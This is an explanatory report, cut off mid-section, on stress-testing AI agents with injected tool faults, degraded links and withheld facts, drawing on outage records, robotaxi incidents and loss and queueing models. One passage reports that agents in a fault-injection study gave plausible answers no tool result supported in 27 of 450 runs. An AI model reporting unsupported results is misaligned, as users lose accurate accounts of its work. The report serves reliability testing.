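# Stress-testing AI systems under degraded networks and incomplete information in repeatable simulated environments

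## What a stress test of an AI system consists of

Stress testing an AI system means giving it a task whose correct outcome the testers already know, then slowing, breaking or withholding things it depends on, and counting how often it still succeeds. Many recent experiments test agents, which are AI models, usually large language models, combined with software that lets them call tools, keep notes and act over many steps. Testers run them in simulated environments so that they can repeat the same faults in later runs and avoid real consequences, such as a lost booking.

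*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines reliability as dependable performance of an intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. By that definition, a benchmark score obtained with flawless tools covers only one, fairly easy set of conditions.

### One booking and what can go wrong with it

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gives agents the task of booking the cheapest flight from London to Paris on 5 January 2026 for a passenger named Bob. The simulated airline database contains two flights, priced at 500 and 300. When every service responds, the agent searches, sees both prices, holds the cheaper flight and confirms it in Bob's name.

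Suppose the first search returns a timeout, the error a program produces when it has waited too long for a reply. The agent tries again and gets an incomplete list, with only the flight at 500 on it. Gupta's catalogue of faults includes both events. A third problem would be a request that leaves out the travel date.

An agent can often get past a timeout by waiting and trying again. Retrying may also fetch the full list, but the agent has to suspect that the list is incomplete, and a well-formed list of one flight gives it little reason to. Retrying cannot recover the date, because no service ever had it, so the agent has to ask for it.

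The timeout and the cut-off list could both come from a degraded network, which delays, loses or damages messages between the agent and everything it communicates with. The missing date is incomplete information, which means that facts the task needs are absent, out of date or vague. This can happen even when the network works perfectly. Operational stress is a shortage of time, memory or computing power in the system itself. The booking agent faces it if it has two minutes to finish and each timeout uses up thirty seconds. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) produced another form of operational stress by adding an oversized reply to the model's context, the text that the model can take into account at once.

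These conditions can overlap. The short flight list starts as a delivery problem but becomes an information problem because it leaves the agent with incorrect information about prices. A clear test description therefore names the impairment, meaning what the testers deliberately made worse ("we cut search replies in half"), and treats its effects as results to measure.

Latency is the time a message takes to travel from sender to receiver, and jitter is the variation in latency from one message to the next. Networks split messages into small units called packets, and packet loss is the share of packets that never arrive. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. A network partition splits machines into groups that cannot reach one another, although each group may keep working internally. Packet loss rarely reaches a language-model agent directly, because ordinary internet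 connections resend missing packets. The agent instead gets a slower reply or, if the loss is bad enough, a timeout.

### Faults, failures and durations

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

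One component's failure can be another's fault. If an overloaded search service stops answering, the service has failed, and its failure is an external fault for the agent. If the agent then books the wrong flight, the agent has failed too, and Bob has the problem. A test therefore has to define faults and failures relative to one system. This is usually the system under test, which is everything whose behaviour the test scores, whether a model alone, an agent, or a team of agents. A fault is then an event in which a tool, link or message does not deliver what it should, and a failure is the system under test not doing its job. Many faults cause no failure. If the shortened list had happened to keep the flight at 300, the agent would have booked correctly and nobody would have noticed the fault.

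An explicit fault, which arrives with an error message or a timeout, is easier to detect than a silent fault, which looks like a normal reply but carries wrong, old or incomplete content. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the two across six language models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The 58.8% overstates how well they detected wrong values, since they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault.

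The word "silent" can be misleading in this literature. Avižienis and colleagues define a silent failure as the absence of any output, and in some fault-injection tools a "silent drop" is a call that hangs forever. Both become explicit faults once a timer runs out and the agent's software reports it.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault passes after one attempt, an intermittent fault comes and goes, and a permanent fault stays until someone repairs it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that corrupts tool calls on schedules based on these durations. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In the program, a transient fault affects a single call and then resets, a permanent fault affects every later call that matches it, and an intermittent fault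 stays active for a random number of calls and affects some of them.

Whether an agent should retry, wait or look for another tool depends on how long the fault will last, which the agent cannot tell from its first timeout. Differences in fault duration also limit comparisons between experiments. In Kraishan's trials, each fault occurred once and later calls behaved normally, whereas 91.3% of the faults that Iannillo and colleagues injected were permanent. A retry that works in the first experiment would usually fail in the second.

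### The parts of a test environment

Every such test needs a task with a starting state, a system under test, a layer that impairs, a checker and a log.

Gupta writes the task as a tuple $(d, S_0, \mathcal{T}, v)$. Here $d$ is the description that the agent reads, $S_0$ is the initial state of the simulated world, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools, and $v$ is a verifier, a function that takes the initial and final states and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. In Bob's case, $S_0$ is the database with two flights, and $\mathcal{T}$ includes tools for searching, holding and confirming. Every run has to start from the same state. Otherwise, a seat sold in one run would be missing from the next, which could change the result.

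The impairing layer sits between the system under test and its environment. The one that Iannillo and colleagues built appears to the agent as the tool server and to the real server as the agent, so neither needs modification. For each call, it reads the tool's name and arguments, checks whether a fault is due, passes on, delays or alters the exchange, and logs what it did. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a layer that can intervene in model calls and messages between agents as well as in tool calls.

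Testers control the layer with a few settings. The fault profile lists which faults to inject, how often, and for how long. Severity is the strength of an impairment, and its meaning depends on the unit it applies to. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), it applies to each eligible tool step, not to each task. If each step independently has a 20% chance of a fault, a five-step task has about a two-in-three chance of at least one. Testers can reproduce the same faults by reusing the seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices. The proper baseline is a null condition, in which the layer runs with every fault switched off, because the layer itself might slow or disturb the agent.

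Small design choices in the layer determine what a test measures. In Gupta's published algorithm, a recoverable fault such as a timeout returns an error message in place of the tool's answer, without making the agent wait. This tests whether an agent reads the error and tries again, but it leaves out the lost time, which could be the whole problem for a traveller whose fare is about to expire. Iannillo and colleagues included 30-second delays and calls that hang, and stopped each run after 3,000 seconds.

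The checker determines whether the run succeeded. Gupta's verifier checks that, in the final state, the cheaper flight has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name. An agent that saw only the shortened list and booked at 500 fails this check, even if its reasoning looks sensible. Iannillo and colleagues instead had a second language model grade the runs against a rubric, which allows partial credit but is a less strict test. In 27 of their 450 runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer that no tool result supported.

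Incomplete information makes an agent's work harder to check. If the request left out the date, Gupta's verifier would give 0 to an agent that stopped to ask for it and 1 to an agent that guessed it correctly. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, argue that an agent has behaved reliably if it recognises that its support is incomplete and abstains or passes the matter to a person. A test that withholds facts therefore needs either a checker that accepts a good question as a success or a simulated user who can answer it.

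The log has to record more than the final score. Pan and colleagues want it to link the task and the exact system configuration to the information retrieved, the tools used, the changes to memory, any human intervention and the effects on the outside world. For a stress test, the most important entry may be exposure, meaning whether a scheduled fault reached the system. Kraishan's missing-tool fault took effect in only 71% of the trials in which it was scheduled, because in the rest the agent never called the affected tool. Kraishan excluded those other trials. Counting them as survived faults would have credited agents with untested robustness.

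### Simulation and emulation

A stress test can simulate or emulate a degraded network. In simulation, a program computes the network's behavior. In emulation, real software exchanges real messages over a link that another program degrades. Guruprasad (2005), in *Issues in Integrated Network Experimentation Using Simulation and Emulation*, distinguishes the two by their clocks. Simulated time is a number that the program advances from event to event, so a run can repeat exactly. Emulation is more realistic, but it has to keep up with real time, so events are not guaranteed to occur in the same order in every run.

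Dummynet, a widely used emulator, shows how the second technique works. Carbone and Rizzo (2009), in *Dummynet Revisited*, describe its basic object, the pipe: a queue of limited size followed by a link with a set bandwidth and a set travel delay. A packet $i$ passing through takes

$$T_i = \frac{l_i + Q_i}{B} + t_D$$

where $l_i$ is the packet's length, $Q_i$ the amount of data already queued when it arrives, $B$ the bandwidth and $t_D$ the travel delay. Take a link of 3 megabits per second with a delay of 32 milliseconds. A packet of 12,000 bits that finds the queue empty needs 4 milliseconds to go out and 32 to travel, 36 in all. If twenty such packets are waiting ahead of it, the total is 116. Nobody set any jitter, yet the traffic produced it.

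Carbone and Rizzo reproduce the parts of a network and let losses and delays arise from the traffic, because effects such as loss depend heavily on what the software is sending at the time. A tester can also set Dummynet to discard 5% of packets at random, which is simpler but doesn't reproduce that dependence.

Tests of language-model agents usually mix the techniques. The airline is simulated, in Gupta's case with little more than a table of flights and reservations, while the model runs on real hardware in real time. A seed therefore fixes only part of the test. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, the seed and the agent's earlier tool calls determined the injected faults, but the model's output varied from run to run, so the tool calls that the faults could affect varied too.

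### From radiation chambers to Chaos Monkey

Engineers deliberately caused faults in computers long before there were AI agents to test. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer surveyed the field in 1997 in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden put a two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber and exposed one processor to heavy-ion radiation, keeping the other as a reference. Other groups forced false voltages onto the pins of chips or used software to overwrite memory. A University of Michigan tool injected communication faults, and researchers used it to study intermittent message loss between neighbouring machines. The survey's general diagram already includes a target system, a source of work for it, a fault injector, a monitor and a data collector. Engineers injected faults because failures in a large system are hard to recreate and waiting for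 them takes too long.

Network emulation developed in parallel. Carbone and Rizzo recall that researchers in the mid-1990s often wrote their own emulators, some of which only dropped packets in a preset pattern. This was a poor test for software that changes its sending rate when it detects losses, and more complete emulators such as Dummynet followed.

The best-known tests of this kind come from the video company Netflix. In a post on its "Simian Army", Netflix (2011) described Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly switched off the company's live servers during business hours, with engineers standing by. The post compares this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every Sunday to make sure you can change it. A companion program, Latency Monkey, added delays between services, and a long enough delay made a working service appear to be down.

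*Chaos Engineering*, by the Netflix engineers Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), turned the practice into an experimental method. Engineers pick a measure of normal operation, which at Netflix is the number of videos users start each second. They predict it will hold steady under some realistic fault, inject the fault for a small group of users, and compare that group with a group without the fault. Basiri and colleagues insist on running these experiments in the live system because no test copy fully reproduces it.

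Unlike Netflix, agent testers mostly do not experiment on live systems. Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2018), in *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling*, treat the live setting as the main difference between chaos engineering and traditional fault injection, which engineers usually do offline. Gupta calls his method chaos engineering, but his agents book simulated flights, so by this distinction it is traditional fault injection. As in other offline tests, mistakes have no real consequences, but the test environment may be simpler than the real world.

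Agent testers also inherit a limit to accidental faults, which this report shares. Avižienis and colleagues class a malicious external fault as an attack, and Iannillo and colleagues leave attacks out, injecting only common problems such as misconfiguration, brief outages and malformed replies. The limit is a choice of scope, since Pan and colleagues count hostile conditions among those a system may have to operate under. A random fault schedule shortens flight lists regardless of what is on them, but an attacker would remove the cheap flight every time, so an agent's success rate under random faults is weak evidence of how it would perform under attack.

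## What incident records and outages show about real failures

Even a random fault schedule needs numbers, and records from deployed systems are a better basis for them than guesses. Developers' bug reports cover the tools that agents call, and providers' status pages cover the models. Two incidents with driverless taxis show what happens when a whole fleet needs help at the same moment, which neither source covers.

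### Bug reports about agents' tools

Iannillo and colleagues took their fault profile from public bug reports about tools that use the Model Context Protocol. Under this protocol, a tool's provider runs a server that publishes the tool's name and the arguments it accepts. The agent's software sends a structured request, and the server returns a structured result or an error. An airline could offer its flight search through such a server, and any agent that follows the protocol could use it. Many developers of these servers publish their code on GitHub, where users report problems in "issues" and programmers propose changes in "pull requests".

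In September 2025 the researchers assembled 1,774 active code repositories from two public directories and downloaded up to 200 recent issues and pull requests from each. They joined the comments on each problem into one thread, which gave them 103,166 threads. After sorting these by keyword and dropping duplicates, build problems and threads in other languages, they had 57,240. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to assign each thread a failure type and duration, at a total cost of about $800. GPT-4o classified 42,411 threads as describing no failure. Another 1,005 lacked a clear type or duration, which left 13,824 for the fault profile.

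| What the tool did | Threads | Share of the 13,824 | Permanent, within the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned an error message | 9,841 | 71.2% | 92% |
| Returned a wrong value in a valid format | 1,889 | 13.7% | 92% |
| Never replied | 1,134 | 8.2% | 85% |
| Returned data of the wrong type or format | 559 | 4.0% | 91% |
| Replied late | 209 | 1.5% | 75% |
| Returned a slightly wrong value | 192 | 1.4% | 92% |

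Explicit errors make up 71.2% of the profile, silent content faults 19.1%, and timing faults (late or missing replies) 9.7%. By duration, 91.3% of the faults are permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. The silent faults include data of the wrong type, which a program that validates its inputs would often catch. The table has no separate row for incomplete replies, such as Bob's shortened flight list. They would count as wrong values, so the table doesn't show how common they are.

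Two senior researchers labelled 117 threads by hand to check the classification, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.93 for the type of failure and 0.80 for duration. The sample contained five threads from each combination of type and duration, or fewer where fewer existed. This covered the rare combinations well, but only five threads represented the 42,411 classified as non-failures. If one in twenty of those described a real failure, the collection would hold about 2,100 more failures than the table shows, and a sample of five would probably include none of them.

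The table shows the relative frequency of reports, but not the chance that a tool call fails, because nobody counted the calls that worked.

Issue trackers also over-represent permanent faults. Someone whose search times out once and works on the second try has little reason to file a bug report, and a maintainer can do little about a problem that won't recur. Suppose users encounter 1,000 transient faults and 10 permanent ones, and report one in 1,000 of the transient faults but half of the permanent ones. The tracker then holds one transient fault and five permanent ones, so permanent faults make up 83% of the reports but about 1% of the faults users encountered.

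The reports can also understate permanent faults, because a single thread about one may represent thousands of failed calls. Cutting the permanent share by some plausible factor would therefore not turn the reports into a failure rate. Iannillo and colleagues accept the reporting bias and call the result a stress profile. Their one outside comparison is a set of 520 software faults from 18 NASA missions, of which 61.4% were reliably reproducible. This supports the idea that lasting faults are common, but it is well below 91.3%, and spacecraft software is very different from a web tool.

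The profile is suitable for testing how an agent behaves when a tool stays broken. To simulate an ordinary working day, a tester should probably include far more transient faults, but cannot determine how many from the bug reports.

### Outages of the models themselves

Most agents also depend on a model that runs in someone else's data centre. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected every outage and incident notice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published by the end of August 2024, covering eight services. They measured recovery time from the notice that staff were investigating a problem to the notice that staff had resolved it.

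Median recovery time ranged from 0.77 hours for Anthropic's API to 1.32 hours for ChatGPT. More than 90% of incidents at each provider ended within ten hours, but between 5% and 8% lasted over a day, which raised the averages to roughly three hours. The median time between the starts of consecutive incidents was about two days for both the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs. Incidents at these two companies were more common on weekdays and peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time.

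User complaints about ChatGPT rose at around 17:30 on 10 April 2024. OpenAI's staff began investigating the outage at 17:56, found the cause at 20:39, released a fix ten minutes later and declared the incident over at 20:56. Finding the cause took 2.7 of the three hours between the start of the investigation and the end of the incident. An agent that checked the status page in the roughly 26 minutes before the investigation began would have learned nothing about the outage.

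Published uptime figures can also depend on how partial outages are counted. OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage, which affects a minority of users, as 0.3 of a minute. By Chu and colleagues' count, ChatGPT had 5,185 minutes of outage between February 2023 and August 2024. Its uptime was 99.66% with this discount and would be about 99.36% without it.

More recent figures are similar. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* lists the providers' own uptime figures for the ninety days up to early September 2026 as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Anthropic's claude.ai. API uptime matters more for agents. OpenAI reported 99.94% for its API, or 78 minutes of downtime over the period, and Anthropic reported 99.5%, or almost eleven hours.

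Real downtime comes in blocks, often of an hour or more, and an agent that retries for a minute and gives up will fail throughout the block. A tester could reproduce an uptime of 99.5% by making one model call in 200 fail at random, but this test would be very easy to pass because a single retry would get past nearly every fault. To imitate an outage, the tester has to keep the model unavailable for longer than the agent's retry limit. The tester can then check whether the agent saved its progress, switched to another model or left a task, such as a booking, half finished.

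Switching to another model only helps if that model is working. Chu and colleagues found that services from one provider often failed on the same day. When one of Anthropic's services had an outage, the chance that any given other one did that day was above 80%. The researchers saw no correlation between providers and suggested using one provider as a backup for another. However, in their data, ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude did, about double its usual rate of one day in nine, though seven days are too few to establish a correlation.

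A backup plan that relied on switching between Anthropic and OpenAI would have failed for part of 3 September 2026. According to Notebookcheck, Anthropic logged an incident across several Claude models from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC, and OpenAI logged one from 14:58 to 16:55, so the two overlapped for 78 minutes. xAI's Grok also had trouble that day, while Google posted no outage for Gemini. Many reports blamed a Microsoft data-centre region, but Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Microsoft's incident history, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a cause.

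Outsiders seldom learn the cause of an outage. Only 6.15% of the incident reports that Chu and colleagues collected included a later explanation. Researchers with access to internal records can learn more about causes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents within Microsoft and found that infrastructure was the main cause in language-model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified 156 high-severity incidents as failures of infrastructure, model configuration, operations or the inference engine (the software that runs the model). Infrastructure deserves particular attention from testers because several services may share it, so a single fault could take down an agent's main model and its backup together. A fault profile that draws each service's faults independently will almost never produce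 this kind of failure.

### Driverless taxis without help or contact

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had already programmed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, though they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up.

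Waymo (2026) added a timeline in a later filing to the state regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Cars waiting for a reply stayed where they were, some at intersections, and made the congestion worse. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the eleven hours, it recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest.

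The remote-help line failed because too many cars needed it at once. If its staff can answer twenty requests a minute and the fleet sends thirty, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits fifteen minutes. Each car follows a cautious rule that works well when few others need help, so a test with one car and one attentive operator would not expose the problem.

The delay also affected emergency services and public transport. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), in its *Reply Comments* (2026), reported that emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One employee stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation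 authority, Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to first responders.

Waymo and the city differ about when the trouble began. Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours. SFMTA records that a fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo in the way, and that dispatchers began calling the hotline at about 3 p.m. These accounts could both be true, since a car can block a road for reasons unrelated to traffic lights. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, so stopping new rides did not quickly clear the streets.

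It is also unclear how much the network contributed to the delays. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the power cut knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo's two accounts attribute the delays to the volume of requests and do not mention lost connections. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the incident an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software was at fault. These explanations require different tests. Testers would reproduce an overloaded help line by delaying operators' replies in proportion to the number of cars requesting help, and a failed cellular network by cutting the link, in which case adding operators would not help.

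Missing information seems to have played a part too, judging by Waymo's remedy. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, so that a car approaching a dark signal has more context and sends fewer requests. During the blackout, hundreds of cars sent separate requests about the same event.

Three months later, on the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road in Wuhan, China, apparently for a different reason. Reuters (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure" and that at least 100 vehicles were affected. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026).

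*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. He could not reach customer service, and it took about half an hour for an automated message in the car to mention a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops pointed to a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system. Zhu was inferring this from outside the company, and Baidu had not publicly explained the outage when the article appeared.

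If Zhu is right, the test to build would cut every car's link at the same moment and record where each one stops. Zhu thought the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. A test that checked only for stopping without a collision would pass a car stopped in a fast lane, so the definition of success has to include the car's final position.

### How slow a real link can be

Between a perfect link and a dead one lies a wide range of delay and loss, and a tester who labels a setting "satellite" or "mobile" needs some reason for the numbers behind it. For satellites, physics supplies a minimum. A geostationary satellite orbits 35,786 kilometres above the equator, and a radio signal travels at about 299,792 kilometres a second. The trip up and down therefore takes at least

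$$\frac{2 \times 35{,}786}{299{,}792} \approx 0.239 \text{ seconds}$$

Over a geostationary satellite link, a request and its reply together take at least 477 milliseconds. The travel delay $t_D$ in Dummynet's formula therefore cannot be lower than 239 milliseconds for this link, whatever the bandwidth. For a satellite directly overhead at 550 kilometres, a typical height for newer internet satellites, the minimum for a request and its reply is about 7 milliseconds. Queues and the route on the ground add to these times.

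Delays on a geostationary link can add up for an agent, even though each round trip takes only about half a second and the agent's model may take several seconds to answer. A secure web connection normally needs two round trips before the request can go out, so the first reply takes at least 1.4 seconds. An agent that makes thirty tool calls and opens a new connection for each waits 43 seconds for travel time alone. The 30-second delay that Iannillo and colleagues injected is about sixty times a geostationary round trip. They chose that value by hand rather than deriving it from the bug reports, and it represents a stalled service much better than a slow link.

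Delay on mobile networks comes mainly from congestion, from waiting for a turn to transmit and from resending damaged data. The distance to the mast adds almost none, since a signal covers ten kilometres in a thirtieth of a millisecond. The main causes vary with the place and the hour, so a realistic mobile setting has to come from measurements on the network in question. A round setting such as 100 milliseconds of delay and 2% loss can still be useful for comparing two systems, but it does not describe any particular network.

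Military radio links are harder to characterise because opponents interfere with them. *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023) quotes analysts who expected American forces to work with degraded communications for the following five to seven years, largely because of jamming. The analysts gave no figures for delay or loss. Their warnings are a reason to test a complete loss of contact, but they do not indicate how long it should last.

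### The missing comparison

The San Francisco blackout is better documented than most incidents, but nobody can say how much of the disruption driverless cars caused. SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday. That Saturday is the closest comparison, but the traffic lights were working then. During the blackout, emergency operators took 3,978 calls, compared with a daily average of 2,785, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. Some of the 42 incidents might have happened with human drivers too. But the city believes its count is too low, because its staff were dealing with the emergency and had little time to file reports.

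Dividing Waymo's 1,593 stops by its 7,000 dark signals would not give a failure rate, because the stops also include cars held up by congestion, erratic drivers and ordinary merges. Waymo adds that even an expert would have to review each stop to judge whether the car had really needed remote help. Other records also lack the data for a failure rate. Status pages do not list the tasks that agents finished during an outage, and issue trackers do not list the errors that agents overcame.

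In a simulator, testers could rerun that Saturday evening with the same traffic and the same dark signals, changing only the number of remote operators or the state of the cellular network. Any consistent difference between the runs would be due to that change. Only field trials could establish how far the result applies to the real city. Testers would still need the incident records to know that the simulation should include a help line shared by hundreds of cars.

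## Mathematical models of failing links and missing information

To reproduce a period of network trouble in a simulator, testers need a rule that determines which messages get through, which arrive late and which facts stay hidden. Several such rules are simple enough for testers to calculate how much retrying will help before they run any agents.

### Independent loss

In the simplest model, the link loses each message with the same probability $\ell$, whatever happened to the messages before it. The probability that $n$ attempts all fail is then

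$$\ell^n$$

At 10% loss, two attempts both fail 1% of the time, and all three of three attempts fail 0.1% of the time. Retries also add few transmissions on average. At loss rate $\ell$, a sender that stops at its first success, or after $n$ attempts, makes an average of $(1-\ell^n)/(1-\ell)$ attempts, which is 1.11 at 10% loss with a limit of three attempts.

Small loss rates matter for long tasks. If a task needs ten messages and each is lost independently with probability 0.1, all ten arrive on the first try with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Allowing one retry per message raises this to $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. The same calculation applies to tool calls that time out.

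All of this holds only if whatever destroyed the first message is gone by the time the second is sent. Radio interference and router overload often last longer than the gap between two messages.

### Bursty loss

The usual model of clustered losses came out of work on telephone circuits, according to Krishnamachari and Gutierrez (2026), in *From Gaussian Fading to Gilbert-Elliott*. Edgar Gilbert published it in 1960, and E. O. Elliott extended it in 1963. The link is always in one of two states, good or bad. At each step it moves from good to bad with probability $p$ and from bad to good with probability $r$. The long-run share of time in the bad state is

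$$\frac{p}{p+r}$$

and the average stay there is $1/r$ steps. In the simplest version, the link delivers everything in the good state and nothing in the bad one, so these two expressions are also the average loss rate and the mean burst length.

A tester sets $r = 0.1$ and $p = 0.0111$ to get 10% average loss in bursts that average ten messages. Suppose an agent sends two copies of a message back to back. The first copy meets a bad link with probability 0.1, and the link is still bad for the second with probability $1 - r = 0.9$, so both copies are lost 9% of the time, compared with 1% under independent loss. The agent would need to send 23 copies in a row to reduce the chance of losing them all to 1%.

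This might suggest that bursty links are simply harder, but they aren't always:

| Two links that each lose 10% of messages | Independent losses | Bursts averaging ten |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies in a row both fail to arrive | 1% | 9% |
| Ten messages all arrive, one attempt each | 35% | 81% |
| Ten messages all arrive, one immediate retry allowed for each | 90% | 83% |

An agent that never retries does far better on the bursty link, because the losses are concentrated in a few tasks, while an agent that retries once does better on the link with independent losses. Reporting only "10% packet loss" therefore doesn't fully specify the test, and two laboratories using that setting could rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

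Waiting before the retry helps on a bursty link. If the sender waits ten steps before sending the second copy, both copies fail 3.8% of the time, and if it waits thirty steps, both fail 1.3% of the time. Waiting doesn't help in some implementations, which advance the link's state only once per message, so the state stays the same while the agent waits. Language-model agents may spend several seconds computing between calls, so a link whose state changes with elapsed time is usually more realistic for them.

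Real links rarely lose every packet in the bad state. In *The Gilbert-Elliott Model for Packet Loss in Real Time Services*, Haßlinger and Hohlfeld used traffic recorded at a Deutsche Telekom router to calculate which packets a smaller link would have dropped. For a trace with 0.7% loss, the all-or-nothing version of the model gave 0.95% loss, while a version that let some packets through in the bad state gave 0.77%. In the second version, bad periods averaged 91 packets, of which the link lost about 44%.

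Haßlinger and Hohlfeld chose these parameters to match how much the number of losses varied over windows of up to 100,000 packets. Their early checks suggested that older fitting methods reproduced the lengths of individual bursts better. Burst length is more useful to match when testing quick retries, because it determines whether the second attempt falls in the same burst of losses as the first.

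The model has a more basic weakness in its constant $r$, which means that a burst that has already lasted an hour is no more and no less likely to end in the next minute than one that has just begun. Krishnamachari and Gutierrez examined this by deriving the two states from a simulated radio signal whose strength drifts up and down. They called the link good when the signal was above a threshold and bad when it was below. With the threshold at the average strength, the chance of changing state at each step is

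$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the signal's strength at one step and the next. A correlation of 0.9 gives a 14% chance of switching, so the link stays in each state for seven steps on average.

The formula gets the average right, but when the signal changed slowly, the simulation produced more very long runs than the two-state model predicts. Krishnamachari and Gutierrez explain that just after the link goes bad, the signal is still close to the threshold and may soon cross back. If it doesn't, it has probably drifted further away, and recovery becomes less likely. Basing the model's transitions on the two previous states instead of one improved the fit, though much less for smoothly varying signals than for jagged ones.

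Long outages of AI services fit the model far less well. A two-state model with ChatGPT's median recovery time of 1.32 hours would produce a day-long outage about once in 300,000 incidents, but Chu and colleagues found that at least one incident in twenty lasted that long. A tester who wants day-long outages has to add them separately or draw durations from the incident records.

Home internet connections are another gap. Ellis, Pezaros and colleagues measured residential links in Britain and Finland for *A two-level Markov model for packet loss in UDP/IP-based real-time video applications* because they saw no good model of loss on such paths. The two-state model is still a sensible default for comparing agents, since its two settings control the amount of loss and its clustering separately.

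### Timeouts and the load that retries add

A link that delivers every message can still cause failures if messages arrive after an agent has stopped waiting. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) treats a significant delay as a loss when the data has to arrive in time to be useful. *Stability of Kalman filtering with Markovian packet losses* (Huang and Dey, 2007) also counts a packet as lost if it arrives too late. If $D$ is the delay and $\tau$ is the time limit, the apparent failure rate is the probability that $D > \tau$. The tester sets the delays, but the agent's software usually sets the limit, so the same slow link may cause no failures for one agent and many for another.

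After a timeout, the agent also can't tell whether the service carried out its request. Suppose the link loses 10% of requests and, independently, 10% of replies. The agent then sees a timeout 19% of the time. In 9 of every 19 timeouts, the service carried out the request but the reply was lost. If the request was to confirm Bob's flight, almost half of the timeouts concern a booking that already exists. Retrying could book him twice, unless the airline's system recognises repeated requests. Repeating a search is harmless, so a test that injects timeouts only into searches will miss this problem.

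Retries can also cause the slowness they are meant to overcome. In the standard model of a single queue with random arrivals and random service times, a reply takes longer than $\tau$ seconds with probability

$$e^{-(\mu - \lambda)\tau}$$

where $\mu$ is the number of requests the service can handle per second and $\lambda$ is the number it receives. Take a service that handles 10 per second and agents that give up after 3 seconds. At 8 requests per second, only 0.25% time out. At 9 per second, 5% do.

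Now suppose each agent retries once after a timeout, and the service keeps working on requests that agents have abandoned. At 8 requests per second, the retries add almost nothing. At 9 per second, they raise the load to about 9.45. This raises the timeout rate to 19%, and the extra retries push the load to 10.7, more than the service can handle. The queue then grows without limit, although the service could have handled the original requests.

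Even the service that receives 8 requests per second and can clear 10 can become overloaded after an outage. If it stops for a minute, 480 requests pile up, not counting retries. When it restarts, every new request waits too long and the agents send it again, so 16 arrive per second while the service clears only 10. The overload continues until the agents stop retrying or someone turns requests away.

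A fault profile that makes 5% of calls time out regardless of what the agent does cannot reproduce this. The simulated service needs a queue, and the test needs enough agents to fill it. Language-model agents complicate the calculation further because their demand is not fixed in advance. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks*, point out that the information an agent receives can change how much reasoning it does next and can trigger new messages to other agents. Sending duplicate messages causes a similar problem by doubling the traffic. Bansal and Gangwani (2026), in *AgentComm-Bench*, tested duplicates between simulated robots but did not model the congestion they might cause.

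### Hidden facts and beliefs

The standard model for missing information is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot directly see the world's true state $s$. When the agent takes an action $a$, the world may move to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives an observation $o$ that depends on $s'$. Each action also brings a reward or a penalty.

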